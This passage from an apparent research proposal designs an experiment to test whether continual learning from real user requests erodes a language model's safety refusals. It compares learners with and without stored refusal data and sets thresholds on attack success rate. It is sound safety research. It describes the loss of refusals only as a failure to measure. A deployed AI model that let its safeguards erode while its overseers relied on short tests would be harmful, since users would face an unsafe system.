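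- The retaining learner updates all its weights with on-policy training and the best available method against forgetting, but sees no safety examples.
- The protected learner is the same as the retaining learner, with stored refusals and harmless requests mixed into every update.

Each would go through 1,000 updates of 20 gradient steps, or about seven months of updates at one every five hours. The 8-billion-parameter versions should each run five times with different random seeds.

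The data should be real requests from consenting users, in the order they arrived. A filter would remove harmful requests, because the forecast is about harmless use. The experiment should run once with a reward for work that a program can check, and once with a reward for users' approval. Only the first run would isolate damage that occurs as a side effect. Another run on the same data, shuffled, would show how much the order matters.

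Testing after 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 updates would show whether the loss of safety levels off or continues. Each test should use 1,000 harmful requests that the model has never trained on, which would give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points at an attack success rate of 5%. Each round of testing should also measure over-refusal, honesty, the new skills and a wide range of abilities the model had before the first update. The three-task chains lack a measurement of these earlier abilities, which is needed to tell whether a model has lost safety in particular or is forgetting in general.

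The retaining learner with checkable rewards is the most informative case. The thresholds in the table are a matter of judgement, but researchers should set them before they start.

| Result after 1,000 updates | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The retaining learner's ASR rises by more than 10 points and is still rising, while its original abilities fall by less than 3 | Strong evidence for the forecast: solving the forgetting of skills does not protect safety |
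| Its ASR rises by less than 3 points at both model sizes | Strong evidence against the forecast for this kind of learner, and for the view that a general solution to forgetting protects refusals |
| Refusals and original abilities decline together | The method has not solved forgetting, so the main objection remains untested |
| The retaining learner loses refusals but the protected one does not | Erosion is real, but routine safety data can control it, which counts against premise 5 |
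| Only the learner rewarded by users' approval becomes less safe | The danger comes from the reward more than from shared weights |

If a model updated by plain fine-tuning became unsafe and one updated with a method for retaining earlier training did not, today's fine-tuning experiments would accurately show the risk of plain fine-tuning but overstate it for models that use better methods. If models with 70 billion parameters lost much less of their safety behaviour than models with 8 billion, that would suggest that experiments on small models overstate the risk for commercial systems.

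The experiment could also test Byrnes's argument. Using only the results from the first 100 updates, researchers would publish a prediction of every score after 1,000 updates, and then continue training. Accurate predictions would justify more confidence in short experiments. If the predictions were wrong, a company would have no good reason to rely on a test of a few updates before letting a model learn for a year.

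A realistic stream of users' requests is harder to obtain than the computing power for the experiment. Training the smaller model on a billion tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and generating its practice answers would add to that, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a leading model. Companies that already train on live use have such a stream of requests. They could answer part of the question now by testing saved versions of their models and publishing how often each refuses harmful requests.
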